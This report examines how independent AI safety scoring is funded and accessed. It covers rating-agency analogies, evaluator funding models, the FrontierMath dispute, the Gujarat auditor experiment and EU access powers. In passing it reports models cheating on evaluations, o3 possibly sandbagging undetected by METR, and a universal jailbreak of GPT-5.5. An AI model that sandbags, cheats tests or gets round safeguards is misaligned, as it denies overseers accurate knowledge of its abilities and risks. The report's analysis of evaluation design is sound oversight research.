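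Egan-Jones, the newcomer, didn't have to be better than S&P to have this effect. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P's bond ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. If the same holds for AI, a small compiler could keep a larger one honest without having better tests, but it would need to be willing to publish lower scores and have readers who noticed them.

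Such a rival may struggle to grow, however. In the model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019), investors who haven't bought the ratings benefit from the choices of those who have, which helps keep agencies like Egan-Jones from dominating the market. The paper also concludes that these agencies' ratings leave society worse off overall because they duplicate work.

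### How far the comparison holds for AI

A compiler can test a public model without the developer's invitation. FAR.AI didn't need xAI's approval to publish its poor result for Grok 4.5. Bolton and colleagues left uninvited ratings out of their model because they considered such ratings extremely rare. Their case for a single rater is therefore weaker for models already on sale, whose developers can leave a bad score out of their advertising but can't stop the compiler from publishing it.

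The developer still chooses which score to quote. xAI could truthfully advertise its third place with EuroSafeAI and never mention the failing grade. The developer also chooses who gets access to a model before release, so a compiler that hopes for early access to the next model has a reason to score the current one leniently. Issuers of complex mortgage products had similar control, according to Becker and Milbourn, because they could avoid a rating by withholding information.

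A compiler that scores models without being asked may still be lenient. S&P and Moody's could rate corporate bonds without an issuer's request, but if Becker and Milbourn are right, competition still made their ratings more generous. Both agencies earned fees from issuers, which gave them a reason to be generous. A compiler that takes nothing from developers is less exposed to this pressure than one that sells them services.

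The effect of competition also depends on how quickly readers can discover a bad score. Agencies rate some bonds ten or 20 years before the debt falls due, so a generous rating can go unpunished for a long time. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with share analysts, who make short-term forecasts and are paid indirectly by the investors who use them. Other researchers have found that competition improved those forecasts. AI scores vary in how quickly their errors show up. A firm whose agent cheats every day will soon doubt a compiler that called the agent honest, but a misleading score for help with biological weapons might never be exposed by a real case. Competition should therefore improve scores on everyday faults more than those on rare disasters.

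Some proposals for AI would give developers more choice over who judges them. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, by the non-profit Fathom, calls for governments to set safety goals and authorise several private bodies to check whether companies meet them. Companies would seek certification voluntarily, and a state might give them some protection from lawsuits in return. Fathom argues that this would put technical experts in charge, keep standards up to date and give safer companies an advantage over their rivals.

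That advantage depends on customers being able to tell a strict certificate from a lenient one. Legal protection would benefit a company even if customers couldn't tell, so it would give companies more reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The government could refuse to authorise the worst certifiers, but the others could still compete to be only just strict enough to stay authorised. A clearinghouse that assigned a certifier to each company would take away the company's choice while keeping several certifiers in business.

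### Whether readers reward accuracy

For competition to make scores more honest, readers must notice when a compiler is careless and switch to a better one. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about how they use public rankings of language models. Seven knew that developers can game fixed benchmarks. Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. One described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space".

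Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they knew. One ranked peers first, then third-party companies, then developers. If most readers behave like this, a compiler may gain little from being more accurate, because its readers distrust all rankings and ask a friend instead. The compiler could still influence them indirectly if the friend had read its work.

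All eight participants knew about gaming, and one brought up the best-known case, Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. They all still preferred this kind of ranking to fixed benchmarks. They had reasons for this, including that real users write the prompts, but their preference suggests that a compiler need not lose its audience after a scandal.

Eight interviews can't establish how readers in general behave. Even with a random sample, seven out of eight would fit a true share anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. This sample wasn't random, because Sadeghi and colleagues recruited participants through one Canadian university and personal contacts. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so it's hard to say that they "continued" to use them. The interviewer also showed participants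 examples of both kinds before asking which they preferred. The interviews concerned rankings in general, and the buyers and officials who might use safety scores may behave differently.

Compilers can make selective quoting harder without waiting for readers to become more demanding. MLCommons makes it easier by banning comparisons between its grades and other benchmarks, which suits a developer that did badly elsewhere. A compiler could instead let developers advertise its score only if they also link to every published safety score for the same version of the model. A developer with one good result and several bad ones would then have to show them all or stop quoting the good one.

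## Who pays for public scores

A compiler that takes no money from developers can publish a bad score without losing a customer, but it still has to pay for staff, graders and running models. Its readers are unlikely to cover these costs, because anyone can use a published score for free. One reader's use also doesn't stop others from using it. Economists call goods with these two properties public goods, and expect markets to supply too little of them.

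Suppose a yearly set of safety scores costs $500,000 to produce and is worth $5,000 to each of 1,000 firms. Together the firms gain $5 million, ten times the cost. But if the scores are public, a firm gets them whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The compiler could instead sell access for $1,000. It would break even with 500 subscribers, but the other 500 firms would go without, as would journalists and the public. Subscribers could also easily email the scores to others. A common explanation for why credit rating agencies stopped charging investors in the 1970s is that photocopiers had made ratings easy to share.

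Testing has also become more expensive, because models that reason at length before answering use more computing power. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this expense makes it hard for start-ups and academic laboratories to reproduce developers' results.

### Donors, governments and members

The non-profit METR relies on donations. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

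METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, as METR's *Why donate?* explains. It used to be less strict. In an undated post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

METR accepts large amounts of free model use from developers. If a developer withdrew this, METR's costs would rise, although it could still buy access to public models. Barnes lists free access as one of METR's conflicting incentives. METR also competes with AI companies for researchers, so it needs more donations as those companies raise salaries.

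Epoch AI shows how much a non-profit can depend on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more. Of the roughly $50.1 million in gifts with a stated amount, $47.8 million came from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. A foundation that sells no models has little reason to care whether Gemini outscores Claude, but it can influence which subjects a compiler tests, and it can end most of the compiler's work by not renewing a grant. Some donors also have ties to AI companies. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it benefits when the industry does well.

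Government grants reduce dependence on wealthy donors but bring political pressure, which can stop publication, as at CAISI. METR receives money from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues call on governments and philanthropists to expand testing outside the leading companies. They name RAND among the organisations already doing some of this work, so their employer could benefit from the advice.

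A consortium such as MLCommons collects membership fees from many companies, so a single member has little financial power over it. If 100 companies paid equal fees, one that left in protest would take only 1% of the fee income. Fees offer less protection when most members want the same thing, such as an easier test.

### Fees from the company being tested

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has the opposite policy from METR. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It argues that evaluators need proper payment for the field to grow into an established industry.

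Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on the result, or grants and investments from a company it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. These rules prevent the most obvious kind of bribe, but a developer that dislikes its results can still hire a different evaluator next time.

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year under a contract that doesn't tie payment to the results. Each year, the evaluator has a 90% chance of keeping the contract if it is lenient and a 60% chance if it is strict. Over the next five years, it can expect to earn about $3.7 million if it is lenient and $1.4 million if it is strict, so strictness costs it about $2.3 million.

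METR's policy removes that pressure but works only while donors give enough. Apollo's policy could support more evaluators, because the money for testing would grow with the industry. METR's policy is the safer choice for public scores, since a compiler can test released models without a contract with the developer. Apollo's makes more sense for private work that a developer would otherwise do itself or not at all.

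An evaluator can also protect its right to decide what it publishes, when, and in what words. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, discloses its funding and keeps control of the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see the reports before publication, but only to identify confidential business information for removal. Such terms let an evaluator publish an unwelcome finding, though the developer may still decline to work with it again.

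### Selling something alongside the free scores

Many compilers fund free public scores with income from another activity. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, explains in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that paid work subsidises the organisation's public data and reports, and that it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants. Its clients since 2024 include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. When choosing clients, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

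Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and custom benchmarking to AI developers and the firms that use their products. It states in *Access the world's leading insights on AI* that model providers cannot pay for results, a change of method or a place on the website. But Artificial Analysis (2025) advertises subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and an "AI Launch Support" service that offers performance metrics, publicity material and "independent validation".

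A compiler that sells developers help with their launches could follow its independence policy to the letter and still favour those developers in smaller decisions, such as which of several accurate results to emphasise on launch day. The developer wants good publicity, and the compiler wants the developer's business for the next launch.

Arena's public leaderboard is now the free part of a much larger business. Arena promised to remain neutral when it became a company in 2025, and that September it began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, announced that its annualised revenue had passed $30 million and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that revenue had more than tripled by June.

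Sacra, a company that researches private firms, reports in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that developers pay Arena according to the number of votes and prompts they use. They can use the service to test models before release. Arena therefore earns more when a developer tests more versions in private, although private testing followed by selective disclosure was the practice that Singh and colleagues most wanted it to curb. Limiting each developer to three private versions would make the leaderboard more trustworthy but could reduce Arena's revenue.

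Arena also has a commercial reason to be careful, because few developers would pay for votes from a leaderboard that nobody believed. That discourages obvious favouritism, but it does much less to discourage a rule that slightly helps every large customer, which readers would struggle to notice.

Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls their findings, according to iAfrica. When it launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, it was also releasing 12 safety benchmarks developed with Nvidia, one of the developers it ranks. The partnership did not get Nvidia good scores in the first results, where it came last against hidden instructions and had models among the worst for cheating. But Nvidia could still have influenced what the 12 benchmarks cover, and a company's staff may find it easier to prepare a model for a test they helped design.

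A compiler that funds public scores itself still has to get the money from investors or customers. Gray Swan (2026) announced in May that it had raised $40 million and had more than 20 customers, including leading AI developers. It named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its services. Suppose a compiler of this kind earns $2 million a year from each of five developers and spends $1 million a year on public scores. If a bad score drives away one developer, the compiler loses twice as much each year as it spends on the scores.

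Gray Swan also sells Cygnal, software that blocks harmful requests and replies, and the public attack competitions supply data for developing it, as Forbes reported. The company may gain Cygnal customers when models look easy to attack. Together, both sources of income could tempt it to judge the models of developers that hire it leniently and exaggerate the weaknesses of other models. No published evidence shows that Gray Swan has done either, but outsiders can't easily rule it out because some of its test items are private.

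Scale AI, which has the most complicated position of the companies here, sells training data to developers and also ranks their models on public safety leaderboards such as Fortress. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. A rival of Meta that scores badly on one of Scale's leaderboards now has to trust that Scale kept the secret questions from Meta and graded every developer's models the same way.

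Scale's data business creates a separate problem that would remain even if Meta sold its stake. Experts who write good test prompts can also write good training prompts. If Scale sold a developer training examples that resembled the prompts in Fortress, the developer's score could rise without anyone leaking a question. Scale could reduce that risk by using different writers for test and training prompts and letting an outsider compare the two sets.

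### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over a developer's funding involved FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The concern was who had seen the questions. FrontierMath tests capability rather than safety, but a developer could pay for a safety benchmark on the same terms.

OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, as Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

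The public did not learn of OpenAI's support for FrontierMath until 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's score of about 25% on the benchmark. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a critical LessWrong post, many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules, such as not discussing problems by email, to keep the questions secret. Some believed they were writing a private test that only Epoch AI would run.

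Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented it from disclosing either who was paying or that OpenAI could see much of the data. In a slightly different account, Epoch AI later said it could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, as long as it did not name OpenAI, but had told only some of them. Both Besiroglu and Epoch AI accepted that the organization should have been more open.

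OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. One contributor doubted that a written promise would be much better, since nobody outside OpenAI could check it. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on them. It could run the test on many experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch AI to test a finished model.

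None of this shows that OpenAI inflated o3's score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the result was genuine, but acknowledged that Epoch AI had not yet verified it and was still developing the held-out set. Outsiders therefore had no test that could settle whether the score was inflated when it came out. The money involved may have been modest, since one commenter estimated from Epoch AI's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make.

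In June 2025 Sevilla admitted that OpenAI's special access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. He promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, offer all AI companies equal access, name the funders when it releases a benchmark, and tell contributors about the funding without waiting to be asked.

The promise did not undo existing contracts. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes a private held-out set of 20 of these problems (40%, compared with 17% of the original 300). A set that small can reveal only a large discrepancy. If a model could solve half of such problems, its score on 20 of them would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Epoch AI has continued to work for OpenAI, including on an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, but it now lists this work on its website.

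### The Gujarat experiment

FrontierMath can't show whether changing who pays would make testers more honest. The best experiment on that question took place in Gujarat, a state in western India, where regulators require many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with a state pollution regulator to change the auditing system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

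| | Ordinary plants | Plants with the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Check on the readings | No systematic repeat | Independent engineers repeated a random sample |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate readings, in the second year |

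The old system produced largely false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of ordinary plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change can't have come only from finding more honest auditors.

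The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a plant from the 50th percentile of emissions to the 42nd. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because random assignment, pooled payment, repeat measurements and a fixed fee higher than plants usually paid all began at the same time. The reward for accuracy came a year later, so researchers can compare reports before and after it, but they can't be sure that nothing else changed. Paying auditors from a central pool might have done little by itself, because an auditor who gets the same fee for any report, and whose readings nobody checks, can save money by inventing them without visiting the plant.

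Some parts of this system would be easier to use for AI. A second tester can send a sample of the same prompts to the same public model at little cost, whereas a plant's emissions may have changed by the time an engineer returns. But repeating a test can miss some errors, such as a faulty grader that both testers use. Gujarat's auditors could also compare their readings with a legal limit, while AI testers disagree about what counts as harmful.

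The finding that pollution fell is harder to apply to AI than the finding that the reports improved. Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant and even close it. A developer with a bad public score usually faces only embarrassment and some lost sales, so it has less reason to improve.

### A common fund

Several proposals for AI would likewise stop developers from paying testers directly. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) call for the leading companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field. In their example, each company contributes 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million.

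They correctly calculated that 0.05% of the spending they assumed, $19 billion to $100 billion a year, is $9.5 million to $50 million. But spending has grown quickly, so the table applies the same rate to the forecasts that three companies gave investors in early 2026.

| Company | Forecast capital spending for 2026 | 0.05% of that |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion | About $100 million |
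| Alphabet, Google's parent company | $175–185 billion | $88–93 million |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $58–68 million |

These three companies alone would contribute about $245 million to $260 million. That estimate is probably too high, because the forecasts cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses. If only half of that spending counted as general-purpose AI, the fund would still get more than $120 million a year, about 12 times CAISI's budget. That could pay for a lot of testing at very little cost to the companies.

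Capital spending is a poor basis for the charge, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power. When Amazon builds a data centre and Anthropic trains Claude in it, the building counts as Amazon's capital spending, so a fund that followed the formula literally could charge Amazon instead of Anthropic. The fund could avoid this by charging each developer a share of what it spends on computing, whether it owns or rents the machines.

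The clearinghouse proposed in Garcia and Siegel Singh's memo for the Federation of American Scientists would also support new auditing firms, which is useful because the field has few. But its fees are opt-in, so developers can again leave others to pay for a public good. If the system costs $60 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each pays $10 million. If two leave, the other four pay $15 million each, and the two that left may still benefit from the public's greater trust in AI.

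Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would make independent evaluation compulsory for the largest developers. It calls for government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Evaluators would have to certify their independence, including by disclosing their income and any shares they own. To prevent "evaluator shopping", government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random.

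This is a notable proposal from a developer, especially as Anthropic had earlier offered to fund outside evaluations directly, according to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. But its strongest safeguards are optional for the government. If the government adopted none of them, a developer would only have to "engage" at least one qualified evaluator, which it could choose and pay itself. OpenAI's plan offers even less protection, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Each developer would hire its own auditor, which would need no government licence and face no rules on financial independence. Fathom is promoting a rival plan.

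Neither Anthropic nor Koivula and Tlaie call for someone to repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests, the way the engineers did in Gujarat. Ratings based on published reasoning might miss an evaluator whose reports read well but whose results are wrong. Since nobody knows how well pooled payment works without repeat tests, a fund should pay for them from the start. If it spent $100 million a year on testing, repeating a random 5% of the tests would cost about $5 million.

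### Who controls the money

A common fund protects an evaluator from retaliation by a single developer. If Google disliked the score it received, it couldn't cancel the evaluator's contract. But the developers as a group could still threaten to stop paying, and whoever runs the fund could refuse to hire evaluators with a reputation for harsh results.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would approve assessors' methods and set the conditions assessors must meet. These powers may matter more than the power to pay. For example, a rule that assessors need years of experience working with leading developers could in effect exclude the most critical outsiders.

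They would also ask the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That would be the quickest way to start, but the same companies would then help write the fund's rules. It would be safer for the companies to commit to several years of payments before anyone chose the managers, and to have no vote on assessors or methods. A legal duty to pay would be stronger, though the government would then have more influence over the fund.

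The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests that only neutral, non-industry funders pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested," while AI companies pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. This would keep developers' money out of the most obviously contested decisions. But settings in the testing tools, such as the scaffold, can also change a model's score, so the companies that pay for the tools would need to have no control over those settings.

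None of these funds would automatically produce public scores. Anthropic would have evaluators publish reviews of each developer's risk report, but those reviews might use different tests and reach conclusions that wouldn't fit in a table. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would pay for assessments, which might also differ between companies. A fund could set aside part of the companies' money for running the same tests on every major model. It could pay only if the compiler published all the results, including those that made the companies look bad, except for details that would help an attacker.

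## Access to models, and when results come out

A common fund could pay for a compiler's staff and computing, but the compiler would still need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. The developer decides whether to give access, for how long and on what terms. A compiler that waits for the release doesn't need permission, but its results come late.

Publication delays matter more when models change quickly. Suppose a developer replaces its main model every 12 weeks, and a compiler takes seven weeks to test a model and publish the result. If the compiler starts on release day, its published score covers the newest model for only five of the 12 weeks. If the compiler gets access four weeks before release, the score covers the newest model for nine weeks.

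### What each level of access lets a tester see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four depths of access that outside evaluators may get.

| Depth | What the tester can do | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the product on sale | How the product behaves, though its filters may hide what the model can do and usage limits may keep samples small |
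| Black-box | Send prompts and read replies before release; perhaps also read the model's reasoning, switch off filters or use a version without safety training | Whether there are jailbreaks or dangerous abilities to fix before release, if the tester is good at finding them |
| Grey-box | Also see how likely the model thinks each possible next word is, and some of its internal activity; train it further on the tester's own data | More precise estimates, and abilities that prompts alone don't bring out |
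| White-box | Also see and change all the model's internal calculations, and inspect its filters directly | Hidden behaviour that testing with prompts may miss entirely |

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a request once in 500 tries, on average. A black-box tester who sends the request 500 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the harmful reply. A grey-box tester can see how likely the model was to begin its reply in a harmful way, so they may find the problem with far fewer requests.

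Evaluators also need information about the model. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds: its training data, the released product's configuration, the results of the company's own tests, and the safeguards in use. For example, a tester who can read the system prompt can tell whether a model didn't answer a dangerous question because it lacks the information or because it was instructed not to answer.

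Charnock and colleagues combine depth, information and time into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The European Union's code of practice requires only "appropriate" access. Under the code, this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to those three phrases, but this is their own reading of the code.

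Developers have reasons besides leaks to limit outside access. An outsider who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size, and one who tests for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and tools that run on the developer's own servers could probably contain these risks. Other industries use such measures, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the researchers' view is partly a prediction.

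Deeper access can make scores harder to compare if developers grant different kinds of it. If one developer supplies a version without safety training and another only switches off its filters, the first developer's model will probably look more dangerous even if the two products are equally safe. A compiler should therefore rank models using only the access that every developer allows, which usually means the public product, and report anything it learns from deeper access separately.

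### What public access cannot show

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its results hold in other settings, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. A compiler with a customer account also cannot examine a model that staff use internally, how well the company guards its models against theft, or how it decides whether a release is safe.

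Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine these things, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. These are separate from the access levels, which describe what a tester received.

| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and speaks mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
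| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and looks at more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, and so could benefit from a larger market for audits. But their point about deception is sound. At today's levels, a careful auditor could still miss something a company had set out to hide.

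METR's testing of OpenAI's o3 shows how limited access can weaken a conclusion. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) uses this case to argue that European regulators need more than API access.

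### The terms developers set

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how eight developers worked with outside evaluators, partly by surveying the companies.

| Developer and model | When evaluators may publish | When they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | After the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the report | Before release, on early versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Without approval if they test the released model independently; after review and possible redaction if they tested it before release | After staff across the company had begun using it |
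| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated | Before release |
| xAI, Grok 4 | After review or possible redaction | Before wide use inside the company |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Without approval, once the model is out | Before wide use inside the company |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Any of these terms may have changed since.

OpenAI's most generous term gives evaluators little new, since any compiler can already test a released model and publish the result. Evaluators who test a model before release work under a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI also has the final say over which excerpts appear in its system card. METR did publish its full report on GPT-5, so the approval requirement doesn't always prevent full publication.

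Google's arrangement gives outside evaluators less say in how their findings are reported. They chose their own methods, but Google's staff received the data, rated how serious the problems were and wrote the internal reports. Google didn't name the evaluators, so readers couldn't ask them whether the company's account was fair.

If outsiders finish testing a model only after the developer's staff have started using it widely, the results can still influence the public release, but they come too late to prevent an accident inside the company.

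### How a future invitation can soften a report

Even an evaluator that is free to publish may soften its criticism of a developer in order to be invited back, and the developer can usually decline to invite it again without breaking a contract.

An evaluator that gets past a model's safeguards after six hours of work could report exactly that, or it could say only that it found a weakness and shared it with the developer, which is working on a fix. Both statements would be true, but the second is less likely to annoy the company, and the evaluator might choose it without being asked. The evaluator could also put the result deep in an appendix, or quietly choose an easier test next time.

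An evaluator whose reputation depends on early access has the most to lose if a developer withdraws it, because its reports would then come out at the same time as everyone else's. A compiler that uses only public accounts is in a much stronger position, because a developer would have to close those accounts to stop the next test, and the compiler could then report the refusal.

It is hard to know how often evaluators soften their reports, because readers never see the wording evaluators rejected. Some evaluators are willing to be blunt. METR was blunt about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating even though it relies on developers for free use of their models, but that is only one evaluator's report on one model.

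A developer could remove much of the pressure on an evaluator by publicly promising it access to the developer's next several models before seeing the first report. The developer could still withdraw access later, but it would have to break its promise.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for broader protection. It calls for employee-level access, including private conversations with staff but not customers' sensitive data. Evaluators could publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, which the company could use only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The company would also have to narrow its non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to its board.

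The letter calls for protection against retaliation, including hostile lawsuits and loss of funding. It doesn't specifically mention not inviting the evaluator back, which is the easiest form of retaliation. It also doesn't specify how many days a company may spend on redactions, and a month would be a long time for a score that goes out of date in three months. The terms are voluntary, but METR, SecureBio and the research non-profit Transluce have begun to use a related standard, AEF-1.

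### Access by law in Europe

The European Commission no longer has to rely on developers to grant access to their models voluntarily. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Act lets its AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the documents the office has requested aren't enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The office may also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

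Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may demand a model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission sets the deadline, and the developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July. It came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

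The Commission may also order a developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, which helps keep the questions secret. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic used settings that stop it from keeping evaluators' prompts and the replies, and OpenAI offered this on request where technically possible. A compiler with a held-out test set should ask for the same protection before sending its first question.

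The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine for breaking the AI Act's newly enforced rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

These powers go well beyond black-box access, but the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds. In April, Uuk pointed out this gap in the draft and asked for public summaries with trade secrets removed, and for the length of an evaluation to reflect the model's complexity and risk. The final text contains neither rule. The Commission also investigates particular models for the purposes of the law, so its findings might not be comparable even if it published them.

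A private compiler also cannot use the Commission's powers for its own scoreboard. Even if the Commission appointed it as an expert, it would have to keep the sensitive information it received confidential.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office's first formal requests for information covered independent outside evaluations, among other subjects. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. An evaluation under Article 92 would be a later step, and the Commission does not appear to have demanded access to a model yet.

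### How long testers get

The May 2026 proposal for a joint report by developers described a later stage in which outside organisations would run the benchmarks in place of the developers. A developer would give them API access to a nearly finished model at least a week before release and tell them which tests to run. The testers would commit to publishing the results at launch. The table compares this one-week minimum with the European code's minimum and with the testing windows developers have given.

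| Window | Business days |
|---|---|
| The May 2026 proposal | At least 5 |
| UK AISI and Apollo Research, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 5 |
| OpenAI's longest | More than 10, up to 15 |
| Google DeepMind's longest | More than 15, up to 25 |
| European code of practice, for most evaluations | At least 20 |
| xAI's longest | More than 25 |

The figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute's comparison and are for the longest access any one evaluator received, so others may have had much less. Charnock and colleagues believed that no leading developer had given an evaluator more than 20 business days of access. xAI's answer contradicts that, but xAI didn't identify its evaluators.

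A week may be enough to run existing benchmarks with software that already works. Suppose a developer lets a tester collect 5,000 replies a day. A test with 12,000 single prompts would take about two and a half days. A test with 1,000 conversations of 30 replies each would take six days. If the tester found a fault in the software on the fourth day, they wouldn't have time to start again. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

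A short test can still reveal a serious weakness. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. But finding nothing in six hours would have been weak evidence that the model was secure. Compilers should publish the length of the test beside the result, especially when the result is good.

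But a developer may keep changing the model during a 20-day test, so the released version may differ from the one in the report. The May proposal acknowledges that checking whether the two match is itself a problem. A compiler could publish a provisional result at launch, then repeat a sample of the test on the released version.

### How fast a scoreboard ages

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026 with four leading models. By 1 December, all four developers had newer models, which appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

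| Model on FAR.AI's board in July | Newer model by 1 December |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Grok 4.7 |

The first replacement came much sooner, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 34 days after FAR.AI's launch. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), who compare models on programming tasks in the Rails web framework, had a score for it the next day. Their test took 63 runs and cost $75. FAR.AI's much larger test would be harder to repeat at that pace.

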